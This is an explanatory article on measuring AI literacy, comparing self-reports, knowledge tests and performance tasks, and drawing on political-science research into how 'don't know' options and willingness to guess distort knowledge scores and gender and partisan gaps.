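# Self-Reported and Measured AI Literacy, and What the Difference Means for Policy

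## What is AI literacy, and how do self-reports differ from tests?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill people need to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence systems, including the ethics of using them. Schools, employers and governments want to know how much of it different people have. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate themselves or by giving them questions and tasks with right and wrong answers. The two methods often rank the same people differently, which matters to anyone who uses the results to decide who needs training or protection.

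### Definitions of AI literacy

Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) gives the definition that researchers quote most often. It describes AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko drew the definition from 150 documents, including research papers, textbooks, university syllabuses and opinion polls. They list 17 competencies, such as telling which devices use AI, understanding that computers often learn from data (including one's own), and knowing the main ethical disputes. They leave out programming because, they argue, most people who encounter AI in daily life will never need to program it, and a coding requirement would put many learners off.

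A second scheme, by Davy Ng and colleagues, divides AI literacy into four dimensions: knowing and understanding AI (roughly, how it works), using and applying it, evaluating and creating with it (which includes judging when AI suits a job), and AI ethics. Test-writers have found this scheme more convenient. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) bases its measures for schoolteachers on it.

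Researchers have not settled on one definition of AI literacy. Jones, in *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education*, reviewed 39 studies of university students and found that 21 quoted or drew on Long and Magerko, while 29 cited Ng's group. In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, which runs the PISA school tests, presented a framework for schools whose four dimensions are engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* lists the lack of a shared definition among the problems the framework should help to solve.

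Most of these differences are matters of emphasis, but one affects measurement. The Commission's definition includes attitudes as well as knowledge and skills. Nobody can mark an attitude right or wrong, so no test can fully cover a definition that includes attitudes.

### Deepfakes, and the skill of spotting them

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. The "deep" refers to deep neural networks, the layered learning software used to make such images, according to *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024). Under the EU's AI Act, such content is a deepfake only if it resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic, according to the text on the website *AI Act Documents*. A cartoon of a prime minister resembles a real person but doesn't meet this definition, because nobody would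 mistake it for authentic.

Knowing all this does not make anyone good at catching deepfakes. Someone who can define the word may still mistake a cloned voice on the telephone for their daughter's, while someone who has never heard it may notice that a speaker's lips lag behind the sound. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about chatbots: knowing that they sometimes invent facts is useful, but catching an invented fact in one's own work, under time pressure, is a different skill. A survey question on whether people have heard of deepfakes therefore measures vocabulary, not the ability to detect them.

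Some tests of AI literacy have a part called "Detect AI". In the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), a German test for adults, this part covers recognising whether an application uses AI, as Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) explain in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*. Despite its name, it does not cover deepfake detection, so a high score is not evidence that someone can spot a fake video.

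### Three kinds of measure

In a self-report, people respond to statements about themselves, usually by agreeing or disagreeing. In an objective test, they answer questions that have right and wrong answers. In a performance task, they use the skill being assessed. Zhang and colleagues wrote both a self-report and a test for the same group of Taiwanese teachers, so their items are easy to compare. *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) is a good source for performance tasks. It sets out the first draft of a school assessment that the OECD plans for 2029.

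| Kind of measure | Example | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report measure | "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree); from Zhang and colleagues | How skilled people believe they are |
| Objective test | Which of four classroom tasks best suits a high chatbot "temperature"?; from Zhang and colleagues | What people know, plus some luck |
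| Performance task | Find out, in a simulated web browser, whether a news story is true; from Vargas-Madriz and colleagues | What people do in that situation |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into a chatbot's choice of words, so raising it makes the text more varied and less predictable. The four tasks in the temperature question all concern a video game: brainstorming new costumes for its characters, writing a guide to its maps, listing the characters' abilities, and writing a step-by-step plan for winning. Brainstorming is the right answer because variety helps with it and would get in the way of the other three.

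A teacher can miss that question simply because they have never met the word "temperature" in this sense. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT), which includes questions that depend on knowing terms such as "tokenization". They argue that such questions may measure unfamiliarity with jargon instead of the ability to use AI in a classroom. Objective tests are marked objectively, but people still choose the questions.

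In the PISA task, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends a trending story through a chat window and asks whether the newspaper can print it. The student reads the story, searches in a simulated browser, opens several pages and looks into who wrote them. The student then rates the story as accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate and sends links to the sources that support the rating. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues explain that the task is simulated because students who pick an option from a list, in an abstract situation, may not do the same thing when they are free to act. A shorter task asks students to judge whether AI made each of a set of images and to explain why. The designers also plan to put deepfakes into some of the longer scenarios.

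Performance tasks are not a gold standard, though. They take a long time, so each person does only a few, and Peh and colleagues point to an old finding from educational testing that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get. A student who does well on the news story may do badly on the next task.

The labels also cause confusion, because many researchers call any test with right answers "performance-based", even if it consists of multiple-choice questions. *GLAT* (2024) applies the term to two earlier tests, one with 25 multiple-choice questions and the other with 30 such questions and a sorting exercise. Neither involves using an AI system.

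Researchers still rely mostly on self-report. Of the 39 studies in Jones's review, 38 used a self-rating scale in some form and five used a knowledge test. Self-rating scales are quick and cheap, and they need no answer key, which would go out of date as chatbots change. Peh and colleagues rightly treat belief about one's skill as different from the skill itself. If the question is why some teachers avoid AI tools, that belief may be exactly what a researcher should measure.

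### Reliability, validity and correlation

Reliability is consistency. If people took a reliable test twice, and learned nothing in between, they would get about the same score both times. The classical theory, which Peh and colleagues summarise, treats each observed score *X* as a true score *T* plus an error *E*:

X = T + E

Reliability is the share of the variation in *X* that comes from *T*. At a reliability of 0.8, four fifths of the variation between people reflects real differences in whatever the test measures, and the rest is noise. Longer tests are more reliable because chance errors cancel out. If a test has a reliability of 0.60, doubling its length with similar questions should raise its reliability to 0.75.

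The weak point in that account is the phrase "whatever the test measures". Zhang and colleagues' self-report scale reached 0.89 on a common index of reliability, which is high. But confident teachers tend to agree with every statement on such a scale, and less confident ones tend to hold back throughout, so we would expect high reliability even if the scale measured only confidence.

Whether the questionnaire measures skill is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. So the same 13 statements could be valid for finding out how confident teachers feel but invalid for choosing which of them should go on a course.

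Criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, bears directly on such choices. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that GLAT scores predicted how well people did on tasks with generative AI, and did so better than people's ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT. The comparison is only suggestive because it included just 83 people. A classroom experiment points the same way. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students' self-ratings predicted neither how they managed a chatbot during a science task nor how well they did on it, though the paper cautions against reading too much into that null result.

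Researchers usually express agreement between two measures as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect rising straight line). If two people are picked at random and the measures are unrelated, the person who scores higher on the first measure also scores higher on the second half the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, this happens about 56 times in 100 at r = 0.2 and about 80 times in 100 at r = 0.8. On a graph with a dot for each person, r = 0.8 looks like a fairly narrow sloping band, while most people would see a shapeless cloud at r = 0.2.

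Verí reports that scores on AICOS, a knowledge test, correlate at 0.58 with another knowledge test and at 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy. This means that if two people are picked at random, the one with the higher AICOS score will also score higher on the other test about 70 times in 100, but will rate their own AI literacy higher only about 51 times in 100.

A correlation between self-ratings and test scores has two limits. First, it shows whether people who rate themselves higher also tend to score higher, but not whether their ratings are accurate. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect even though every rating was wrong. Second, measurement error lowers it. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 should not correlate much above 0.7 even if they measure the same thing, so a low correlation can mean that people misjudge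 themselves or only that one of the measures is poor.

### Two people with the same skill

Suppose Rosa and Emil take a test of 20 questions, each with four possible answers. Each of them knows 12 answers and has no idea about the other eight. Rosa is confident by temperament, and Emil is cautious.

On a self-report they come out far apart. Rosa gives herself a 5 for skill with AI and Emil gives himself a 3.

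Suppose the test now includes a "don't know" option that earns no marks. Rosa guesses at the eight questions she can't answer and gets two right on average, while Emil ticks "don't know" for the same eight. Rosa scores about 14 and Emil scores 12, although they know the same things.

Without the option, both must answer every question, and they score about 14 on average. These averages are correctly equal, but each includes two answers that the person did not know, and one person may be luckier than the other on any given day.

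The gap on the self-report and the gap on the "don't know" test come from different errors, though they look alike and people often confuse them. Self-rating error is a mismatch between people's skill and how they describe it. Rosa may overestimate herself. Emil may judge his skill accurately but compare himself with the programmers at the next desk, or he may think it rude to boast. Luck plays no part, because a self-rating from 1 to 5 has no right answer to guess.

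Guessing error can occur only when a question has a right answer that people might pick without knowing it. If people may decline to answer, the error favours those who decline less often when unsure, whatever they think of their abilities in general. A student with years of exam practice may rate herself modestly and still never leave a question blank. Performance tasks that end in a choice are also open to guessing. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether each video is real or fake will be right about half the time.

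The two errors therefore need different remedies. Removing the "don't know" option does not make a self-report more accurate, and replacing a self-report with a test that has the option removes self-rating error but introduces guessing error. If confident people both rate themselves highly and guess more, confidence will raise both their self-ratings and their test scores. This will increase the correlation between the two and make self-reports look like a better guide to knowledge than they are.

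## How does willingness to guess distort a knowledge score?

Suppose Rosa and Emil now take a harder test, with ten four-option questions, and each knows four of the answers. Emil ticks "don't know" for the other six and scores 4. Rosa guesses all six and can expect 6 × ¼ = 1.5 extra marks, for a total of 5.5. Anyone who saw only the totals would think she knew over a third more than Emil.

### The correction for guessing

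Test designers have long had a remedy:

corrected score = R − W / (k − 1)

R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options per question. A "don't know" counts as neither right nor wrong. Rosa expects 5.5 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones, so her corrected score is 5.5 − 4.5/3 = 4. Emil has no wrong answers, so his score stays at 4. Someone who guesses blindly among four options gets, on average, three wrong for every one right. Dividing the number of wrong answers by three therefore gives a rough estimate of how many right answers were luck.

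The distortion grows when questions have fewer options. If each question had only two, Rosa would expect three lucky answers instead of 1.5, and a total of 7. The correction would still bring her back to 4 (7 − 3/1), but the uncorrected score would overstate her knowledge by twice as much. Any test made up of "real or fake?" questions has this problem. *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* reports that the number and difficulty of the options have large effects on measured knowledge, so two researchers who ask the same question with different options may reach different estimates of how much the public knows.

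More generally, if a test has N questions and someone knows K of the answers, the expected gain from blind guessing is

p × (N − K) / k

where p is the share of the unknown questions that the person guesses at. Rosa's p is 1 and Emil's is 0. A guesser who knows nine answers out of ten gains only a quarter of a mark, while one who knows a single answer gains 2.25, so hard tests suffer more from guessing than easy ones. The formula applies to groups as well. If men guess at 80% of the questions they can't answer and women at 50%, and everyone knows four answers, men will come out 0.45 marks ahead on average. Luck evens out over a large sample. A difference in p does not, and a bigger survey will only make the false gap look more certain.

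The correction is right only on average. If all six of Rosa's guesses fail, it cuts her score to 2, and if three succeed, it leaves her with 6. It also assumes that she guesses blindly. Suppose she can rule out two of the four options on each of the six questions. She can then expect half her guesses to succeed, giving her seven right and three wrong, and the correction gives her 6. Emil could have ruled out the same options but said "don't know", so he still has 4. Tsai and Lin (2017), in *Modeling Guessing Components in the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, found that partly informed people are the most successful guessers. Well-informed people don't need to guess, and barely informed people fall for the attractive wrong options.

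### How political scientists met the problem

Surveys of political knowledge ask factual questions, such as how many years a US president's term lasts. For decades interviewers encouraged people who were unsure to say "don't know", and researchers scored that answer as wrong. Men nearly always outscored women. Lizotte and Sidman (2009) recount in *Explaining the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge* that earlier researchers still found a sizeable gap after controlling for education, income, occupation, interest in politics and several other factors.

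In a series of papers between 1999 and 2001, the political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that willingness to guess depends partly on personality, so a survey that offers "don't know" underestimates what the public knows and distorts comparisons between groups. *Developing Valid Knowledge Scales* (Mondak 2001) compared question formats and ways of handling "don't know" answers, using the 1998 pilot of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and a survey of the Tallahassee area in Florida. In that paper and in *Asked and Answered*, written with Belinda Davis and also published in 2001, he found that scores generally rise when interviewers discourage "don't know". He recommended multiple-choice questions that do not offer it, as is normal in educational testing.

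Higher scores alone prove little, because people who guess instead of answering "don't know" will sometimes be right by luck. *An Experiment on the Measurement of Political Knowledge in Surveys* (Sturgis, Allum and Smith, 2008) found that people who had answered "don't know" did no better than chance when pressed for a best guess. Even if Emil knows nothing about the six questions he answered with "don't know", Rosa still scores 1.5 marks more than he does.

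Mondak and Mary Anderson applied the argument to men and women in 2004. They reasoned that if men guess more readily, the usual scoring inflates their lead, and they examined how an explicit "don't know" option affects each sex's scores. The measured gap fell by almost half once they allowed for the difference in guessing. They warned against treating guessing as a complete explanation, and Jerit and Barabas quote the warning with approval in *Revisiting the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge* (2016).

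### Lizotte and Sidman's twelve surveys

To see whether the result would hold over a longer period and a much larger set of questions, Lizotte and Sidman pooled 12 US surveys with more than 16,000 respondents. Ten came from the American National Election Studies, one of them from 1972 and the other nine from 1986 to 2004. Lizotte and Sidman sorted the surveys' 122 knowledge questions into five topics: American politicians, foreign leaders, the constitution and structure of government, current events, and US political history.

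In the 11 surveys that recorded "don't know" separately from refusals, 14.8% of the 7,558 men and 23% of the 9,115 women gave that answer. In a second analysis, which allowed the difference to vary by topic and year, women were more likely than men to say "don't know" on every topic in every survey, by a margin ranging from about 25% to 100%. The difference was largest for current events and smallest for the constitution.

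This shows that women decline to answer more often, but not how much of the gap in scores comes from declining, because some of the women who declined may not have known the answer. To estimate that share, Lizotte and Sidman used item response models, which estimate each person's knowledge and each question's properties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

### The three-parameter model

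The version they used has this form:

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a person answers a given question correctly. θ (theta) is the person's knowledge, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other three symbols describe the question.

- b is its difficulty. When θ equals b, the person's chance is exactly halfway between g and 1.
- a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises as knowledge passes b. Nearly everyone who knows the subject gets a highly discriminating question right, and nearly everyone else gets it wrong.
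- g is the guessing floor, the chance that someone with no relevant knowledge answers correctly.

On a question with g = 0.25, a = 1.5 and b = 0, someone of average knowledge has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 96% for someone two standard deviations above average and 29% for someone two below. It never drops under 25%, however little a person knows.

A guessing floor makes a correct answer weaker evidence of knowledge. If nobody could guess, a very knowledgeable person (θ = 2) would be about 45 times as likely as a rather ignorant one (θ = −1) to answer a hard question (b = 2, a = 1.5) correctly. With a floor of 0.25, the ratio is about 2.4. In a model with a floor, a surprising correct answer therefore raises an otherwise weak respondent's score only a little, which is sensible because the answer was probably a lucky guess.

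But g is a property of the question, so it is the same for Rosa and Emil even if only one of them guesses. Lizotte and Sidman therefore fitted the model twice. The constrained version gave each question the same a, b and g for men and women, as most research assumes. The unconstrained version let these values differ between men and women. If men with no idea always guess at a four-option question, their g is 0.25. If women with no idea guess half the time and otherwise say "don't know", their g is 0.125, and a right answer from a woman is better evidence of knowledge than the same answer from a man.

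Differential item functioning occurs when equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering the same question correctly. Lizotte and Sidman illustrate it with first-year high school students and constitutional lawyers answering a question about the Fifth Amendment. The example is confusing because the lawyers know more law, and θ should capture that difference. A clearer example would be the question about chatbot temperature that Zhang and colleagues gave teachers, which involves a video game. Two teachers who understand AI equally well might have different chances of answering it correctly if only one of them plays games.

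### What happened to the gap

Under the constrained model, men scored higher than women in all 12 surveys, and every difference was statistically significant. Under the unconstrained model, women's estimated knowledge rose in ten of the surveys, and the gap in those ten shrank by between 12.6% and 135.3%. A reduction of more than 100% means that women scored higher than men, which happened in 1994. In 1996 and 1998 no significant gap remained. Overall, the gap fell by 36.4%.

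The gap between men's and women's scores grew in the 1972 and 1986 surveys, by 22.6% in 1986. Lizotte and Sidman report this but do not explain it. They had also predicted that the gap would disappear once the model allowed for differences between the sexes, but a significant gap remained in most surveys, which they call troubling.

The 36.4% can reflect more than guessing, although journalists and later researchers usually present it as the share of the gap that guessing explains. The unconstrained model lets difficulty, discrimination and the guessing floor all differ between men and women. A question can be harder for women than for men with the same overall knowledge, either because women hesitate when half sure or because fewer of them have come across that particular fact. The model treats both effects as properties of the question and removes them from the gap. A stricter test of guessing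 would have let only the guessing floor (g) differ and kept difficulty and discrimination equal.

Another weakness is that the method must hold one question per survey equal for men and women to put both groups on the same scale. Lizotte and Sidman used the first question each time. When every other question is free to differ, the comparison between the two averages depends almost entirely on that one. If women answer "don't know" to it more often, or if it concerns something men really do know better, the whole estimate is biased. This may be part of the reason the results vary so much between surveys.

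The timing is also odd if guessing is the whole mechanism, because one would expect the largest adjustments in the years when people said "don't know" most. The gap closed or reversed from 1994 to 1998, but Lizotte and Sidman's own analysis estimated a far lower baseline rate of "don't know" answers from 1990 to 1998 than in other years. They suspect the rate was lower because of a change in how the election study ran its interviews.

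Lizotte and Sidman caution that some statisticians argue estimates from the three-parameter model are not consistent, meaning that they may not settle on the true value however much data one collects. The guessing floor is usually the cause, because it can be estimated only from people who know very little, and most surveys include few of them. For example, a question with g = 0.25, a = 1.5 and b = 0 and another with g = 0.15, a = 1.3 and b = −0.25 have chances of a correct answer within two percentage points of each other for everyone from θ = −1 to θ = 2. The gap is larger only among the least informed, at 29% against 23% when θ = −2.

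Lizotte and Sidman bootstrapped their estimates to make them more stable. They drew 10,000 random samples with replacement from their own respondents, fitted the model to each and averaged the results. Bootstrapping shows how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, but it can't correct one that converges on the wrong value, so the objection stands. Still, the unconstrained models yielded more information about women's knowledge, especially at the upper end, and lost almost none about men's.

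### Other ways to separate guessing from knowledge

The three-parameter model is shaky, but other methods with different weaknesses give similar answers. In *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge*, Winkler (2024) reanalysed telephone interviews with 950 American high school seniors in ten states. Her model separates whether a student answers a question from whether the answer is right, so each student gets one estimate for willingness to answer and another for knowledge, and a "don't know" never counts as a mistake.

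When Winkler scored "don't know" as wrong, as is usual, the average young man had a 79% chance of answering a question correctly and the average young woman 70%. When she separated willingness to answer from knowledge, the gender gap in knowledge fell by 44%, from 0.51 to 0.28 on the log-odds scale, but remained statistically significant. Willingness and knowledge correlated at 0.64, so students who answered more questions also tended to know more, and those who chose "don't know" often did not know the answer.

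A third method adjusts scores on closed questions with a latent class model, which sorts people into hidden groups such as those who know an answer and those who guess it. Deliberative Polls survey a sample of the public before and after the participants discuss an issue. According to PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science papers, applying the method to these polls halved the knowledge gap that existed before the discussion.

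The simplest method is to ignore "don't know" answers and calculate the share of the remaining answers that are correct. Fortin-Rittberger (2016), in *Cross-National Gender Gaps in Political Knowledge*, did this with post-election surveys from 47 countries and almost 300 different questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, men led women by 0.11 when "don't know" counted as wrong and by 0.06 when it was excluded.

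That drop seems to support the guessing explanation too, but the remaining gap matters more because this way of scoring favours cautious people. Emil gives four answers and gets them all right, for an accuracy of 100%, while Rosa expects 55%. If men and women knew equally much and men merely guessed more, women's answers would be more accurate than men's. Fortin-Rittberger found that they were less accurate, so some of the gap must come from something other than a greater readiness to guess.

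Jerit and Barabas reached the same conclusion by leaving out the "don't know" option. They gave 440 political science students and 274 online workers questions with pictures, which earlier research had found to narrow the gender gap, and included a question about a female senator. In the groups that received no helpful information beforehand, women still trailed men by 16 percentage points on average. The samples were not representative of the public, and a 2015 poll of 804 Ohio voters had the opposite result. According to an LSE blog post, women in that poll scored significantly lower than men only among voters who saw a "don't know" option, and then only on some subjects.

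In Lizotte and Sidman's data, women said "don't know" about eight percentage points more often than men. If women had guessed on those extra questions and got a quarter right, their average score would have risen by about two points. If they had got half right, it would have risen by about four. Jerit and Barabas report that women trailed men by 7 to 12 points on all but one question in a 2013 national survey by the Pew Research Center. The surveys differ, so the comparison is rough, but guessing seems to account for a good part of such a gap, though not all of it.

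### Does risk aversion explain it?

Lizotte and Sidman argue that women guess less than men because they are more averse to the risk of a wrong answer, but their surveys don't measure risk aversion. They take the idea from earlier research, in which, for example, women judged nuclear war more likely and worried more about the safety of nuclear power. Those findings are only distantly related to how someone answers a question about which party controls the House of Representatives. The earlier consensus on risk aversion has also weakened. IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes* notes recent evidence that the differences are smaller than economists had thought and depend on how researchers measure them.

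Guessing carries no obvious risk, since a wrong answer and a "don't know" both score zero and respondents have no prize to lose. They may, however, fear looking foolish in front of the interviewer. Fortin-Rittberger found that the way a survey is conducted (face to face, by telephone or on a form) strongly affects whether women give an answer, which fits embarrassment better than a fixed dislike of risk.

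Willingness to answer also depends on the topic. The Argument's *What women "don't know"* reports that, in the magazine's own polling, women chose "I don't know" more often than men on all but eight of 98 questions, and that six of the eight had some connection with parenting. Most of the questions were about opinions and had no right answer. Even so, familiarity or confidence would explain the pattern better than a general aversion to risk, which would not obviously disappear when the subject is children.

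The most direct test comes from a mathematics contest for schoolchildren in Madrid. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, persuaded the organisers to mark the two halves of the paper differently, and collected almost 10,000 tests over three years. Each of the 25 questions had five options, and a right answer earned five points. On the first 13 questions, a wrong answer and a blank both earned nothing. On the last 12, a blank earned one point. A blind guess also earns one point on average (5 × 1/5), so a pupil who could rule out even one option would, on average, gain by answering.

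In the first half, where a blank could never help and a wrong answer lost no marks, girls already left more blanks than boys, by 0.17 standard deviations. The one-point reward for blanks in the second half added a further 0.14. More than half of the total difference thus appeared where fear of losing marks could not have caused it. Girls already stood about 51 places below boys in a typical ranking of 1,000, and the reward lowered them by about ten more. It hurt good pupils most. Among pupils with low marks in mathematics, Iriberri and Rey-Biel found no significant difference between the sexes in willingness to guess.

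They also asked pupils about their confidence and attitude to risk, and concluded that risk aversion was the main cause. But they measured attitude to risk by asking when pupils had answered questions in the second half, with replies that ran from "when I was absolutely sure" to "always". This is close to asking how many questions pupils had left blank, so it is unsurprising that the replies predicted the blanks, and the result is weak evidence about why pupils left them.

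Mondak and Anderson had pointed to self-confidence instead, and Lizotte and Sidman's surveys could not distinguish between the two explanations. Other researchers doubt both. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, found that the meaning of a "don't know" hardly varies with personality. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy* (2021), which measures how strongly people believe each answer, disputes that such replies show women are afraid of financial questions.

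If people hold back because they fear losing marks, test designers should only need to tell them that wrong answers lose no marks. The pupils in Madrid were told this for 13 questions, and the girls still left more blanks. Removing the "don't know" option works whatever the motive. Miller and Orr (2008), in *Experimenting with a 'Third Way' in Political Knowledge Estimation*, ran a web survey in three versions, which encouraged "don't know" answers, discouraged them or left the option out. Scores were highest in the version without it. However, removing the option adds luck to everyone's total. On the ten-question test, six blind guesses produce a standard deviation of about one mark.

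## Do "don't know" answers hide real knowledge?

Scores go up when researchers take the "don't know" option away, and political scientists disagree about why. Mondak and the researchers who follow him think many of the extra right answers come from knowledge that people had kept to themselves, and that some people, especially women, keep back more than others. Their critics think people who answer "don't know" mostly don't know, so the extra right answers are lucky guesses and forcing people to guess only adds noise.

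The dispute is over how many people who say "don't know" are like Emil when he declined to answer even though he could rule out two of the four options.

### Pressing people for a guess

Sturgis, Allum and Smith tested this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* by asking everyone who said "don't know" for a best guess. They found that the guesses were no better than chance, and so advised other researchers to be cautious about Mondak's recommendations.

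How much hidden knowledge could such a test miss? If a share h of the people who said "don't know" actually know the answer, and the rest guess blindly among k options, the share of right guesses will be

h + (1 − h) / k

When 100 people who answered "don't know" are asked to choose among four options, about 25 will be right if none of them knows the answer. If 20 of them do know it, about 40 will be right (20 + 80/4), a difference that would be easy to see. But luck can easily move the count by eight in either direction, so a result of exactly 25 would still be compatible with about 11 people knowing the answer.

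A small number of "don't know" answers probably do hide real knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, an appendix to a statistical paper on how to measure learning, draws on several earlier experiments to suggest that roughly 3% of the people who know a fact still tick "don't know" on a closed question. If 60 people in 100 know a fact and 20 tick "don't know", about two of those 20 knew it, or nearly one in ten. The survey as a whole would still understate the share of people who know the fact by less than two percentage points.

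Robert Luskin and John Bullock instead randomised interviewers' instructions in two national US surveys to test whether discouraging "don't know" would bring out more knowledge. According to *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), a blog post about their paper, it did so only slightly on open questions, which people answer in their own words. On closed questions, where people choose from a list, Luskin and Bullock judged the gain spurious. Open questions are the better guide here because hardly anyone can guess the name of a foreign leader without a list. Luskin and Bullock concluded that anyone looking for "large caches of hidden knowledge" should look elsewhere, and that interviewers should never discourage "don't know".

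In their data, 60.7% of answers were right when interviewers discouraged "don't know", and correcting for guessing reduced this to 47.1%. From this difference, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) calculate in *A Measurement Gap* that 22% of the right answers came from guessing. This figure is rough because the correction assumes that every wrong answer is a blind guess. People who firmly believe something false make it too high, and people who rule out an option or two before guessing make it too low.

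Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the experiment on three online platforms. They found the same result on two, a large academic election survey and Google Surveys. On the third, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks, respondents did hide knowledge behind "don't know" answers. Brown and Pope attribute this to workers having learned to avoid mistakes because they face constant attention checks and quality controls.

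Whether people hide knowledge depends partly on the consequences they have faced for wrong answers. Researchers who give AI quizzes to paid online workers, or to employees who suspect that their manager will see the results, should expect respondents to be more cautious than those in a national telephone survey.

### Do wrong answers show more knowledge than "don't know"?

Jessee found that people who answered "don't know" to a question knew less than people who got it wrong. This contradicts Mondak's argument that "don't know" is a sign of partial knowledge, between a wrong answer and a right one. Jessee used an item response model that treats right, wrong and "don't know" as three separate outcomes and doesn't assume in advance whether "don't know" or a wrong answer shows more knowledge. The result held for people at the high and low ends of each of the five standard personality traits.

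This makes sense because a wrong answer often takes some knowledge. Someone who names last year's finance minister has at least been following the news, while someone who has never heard of any finance minister has no name to give.

However, any such model estimates people's knowledge from their answers, and habitual decliners give fewer right answers partly because they decline. A low estimate may therefore reflect their reluctance to answer rather than ignorance. Winkler avoids this problem by estimating willingness and knowledge separately, and in her data students differed far more in willingness (a variance of 4.3) than in knowledge (0.74). The two had a correlation of 0.64, which supports Jessee's general point that people who say "don't know" tend to know less, but is low enough to allow many exceptions like Emil.

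### Hidden knowledge among women in Spain

An average over all respondents can hide differences between groups. In *The Gender Gap in Political Knowledge* (2017), Mónica Ferrín, Marta Fraile and Gema García-Albacete looked for differences between men and women, using experiments in a face-to-face survey of a representative sample of Spaniards. They varied whether questions were open or closed and how interviewers handled "don't know" answers.

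The way interviewers handled "don't know" answers affected the gap between men and women, but the use of open or closed questions did not. When interviewers discouraged "don't know" answers, women revealed knowledge that those answers had hidden, while men mostly guessed more.

Researchers can test whether "don't know" answers hide knowledge by discouraging them and checking how often the answers people give instead are correct. Suppose 20 people who would have said "don't know" are persuaded to answer a four-option question. Guessing alone would get about five right, so if 12 are right, several almost certainly knew the answer.

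Shen and colleagues list this experiment among the evidence that the tendency to tick "don't know" does not vary by gender. The original paper concluded nearly the opposite, that men and women use the option differently and mean different things by it. The experiment is the best evidence for Mondak's side, but it does not contradict Sturgis, Allum and Smith as directly as it seems to. If women who tick "don't know" have a modest amount of hidden knowledge and men who tick it have none, their pooled results could easily look like chance.

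### Partisans and the cost of guessing

Guesses can be biased. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions on topics such as unemployment, and Shen and colleagues wanted to know how much of the difference comes from people guessing in favour of their own party. They define the partisan gap as the difference in the share of right answers between people whose party looks good if the facts are known and people whose party looks bad.

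In 2017 they put nine questions to workers on Mechanical Turk. Two versions of the survey resembled commercial polls, with no "don't know" option and nothing to discourage guessing, and the partisan gap was 35 points in one and 38 in the other. Two more versions offered "don't know" and asked people to choose it if they didn't know the answer. The gap in those was 21 and 22 points. The versions also differed in how much background came before each question, but this seems to have mattered little. Because both of the later versions included the option and the request, we can't tell which reduced the gap more.

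Bullock makes a stronger claim in Northwestern IPR's *How does partisanship shape voters perception of the facts*, saying that the partisan gap "collapses" when people get even slight encouragement to say "I don't know". In these data, the gap shrank by about 40% but remained large.

Another of their experiments shows that partisan cues affect how people guess. In a national survey in 2012, Shen and colleagues asked whether unemployment had gone up or down since the 2010 elections. Half the sample was reminded that the Republicans had regained control of Congress in those elections, and the other half that the Democrats had kept the Senate. Unemployment had fallen, which suited President Obama's party. The partisan gap was about 4 points after the Republican reminder and about 20 after the Democratic one. Neither reminder contained information about unemployment, so the extra 16 points must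 come from how people answered.

For a fifth group of the Mechanical Turk workers, Shen and colleagues replaced the options with a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true) and counted an answer as knowledge only if the person was completely certain and right. This cut the gap from 22 points to about 10.

In a second survey, of 1,059 people, the stricter scoring sharply lowered scores but did not significantly change the gap across the four questions combined. On three questions, about a quarter of people picked the right option from a list, but only 1% gave it a 10 and every wrong option a 0. On the fourth, about an executive order on immigration, the share counted as correct fell from 78% to 7%. When so few people are counted as correct, there is little room for a gap, which may also explain some of the narrowing in the first survey.

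Better evidence that the stricter formats improve measurement is that their scores correlate more strongly with education, interest in politics and intention to vote (criterion validity). The average correlation was 0.11 for the version that most encouraged guessing, 0.30 for the plainest version with a "don't know" option, and 0.35 for certainty scoring. Confident people may report both more interest and more certainty, which could inflate the last figure. But confidence is unlikely to explain the correlation with education, which rose from 0.08 to 0.30.

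The evidence on reliability is more mixed. Certainty scoring had the highest reliability index, 0.81. But the version that most encouraged guessing reached 0.74, close to one of the "don't know" versions (0.75) and above the plainest one (0.65). Shen and colleagues suggest that partisans who guess in their party's favour do so repeatedly, so their answers are consistent even though they are guesses.

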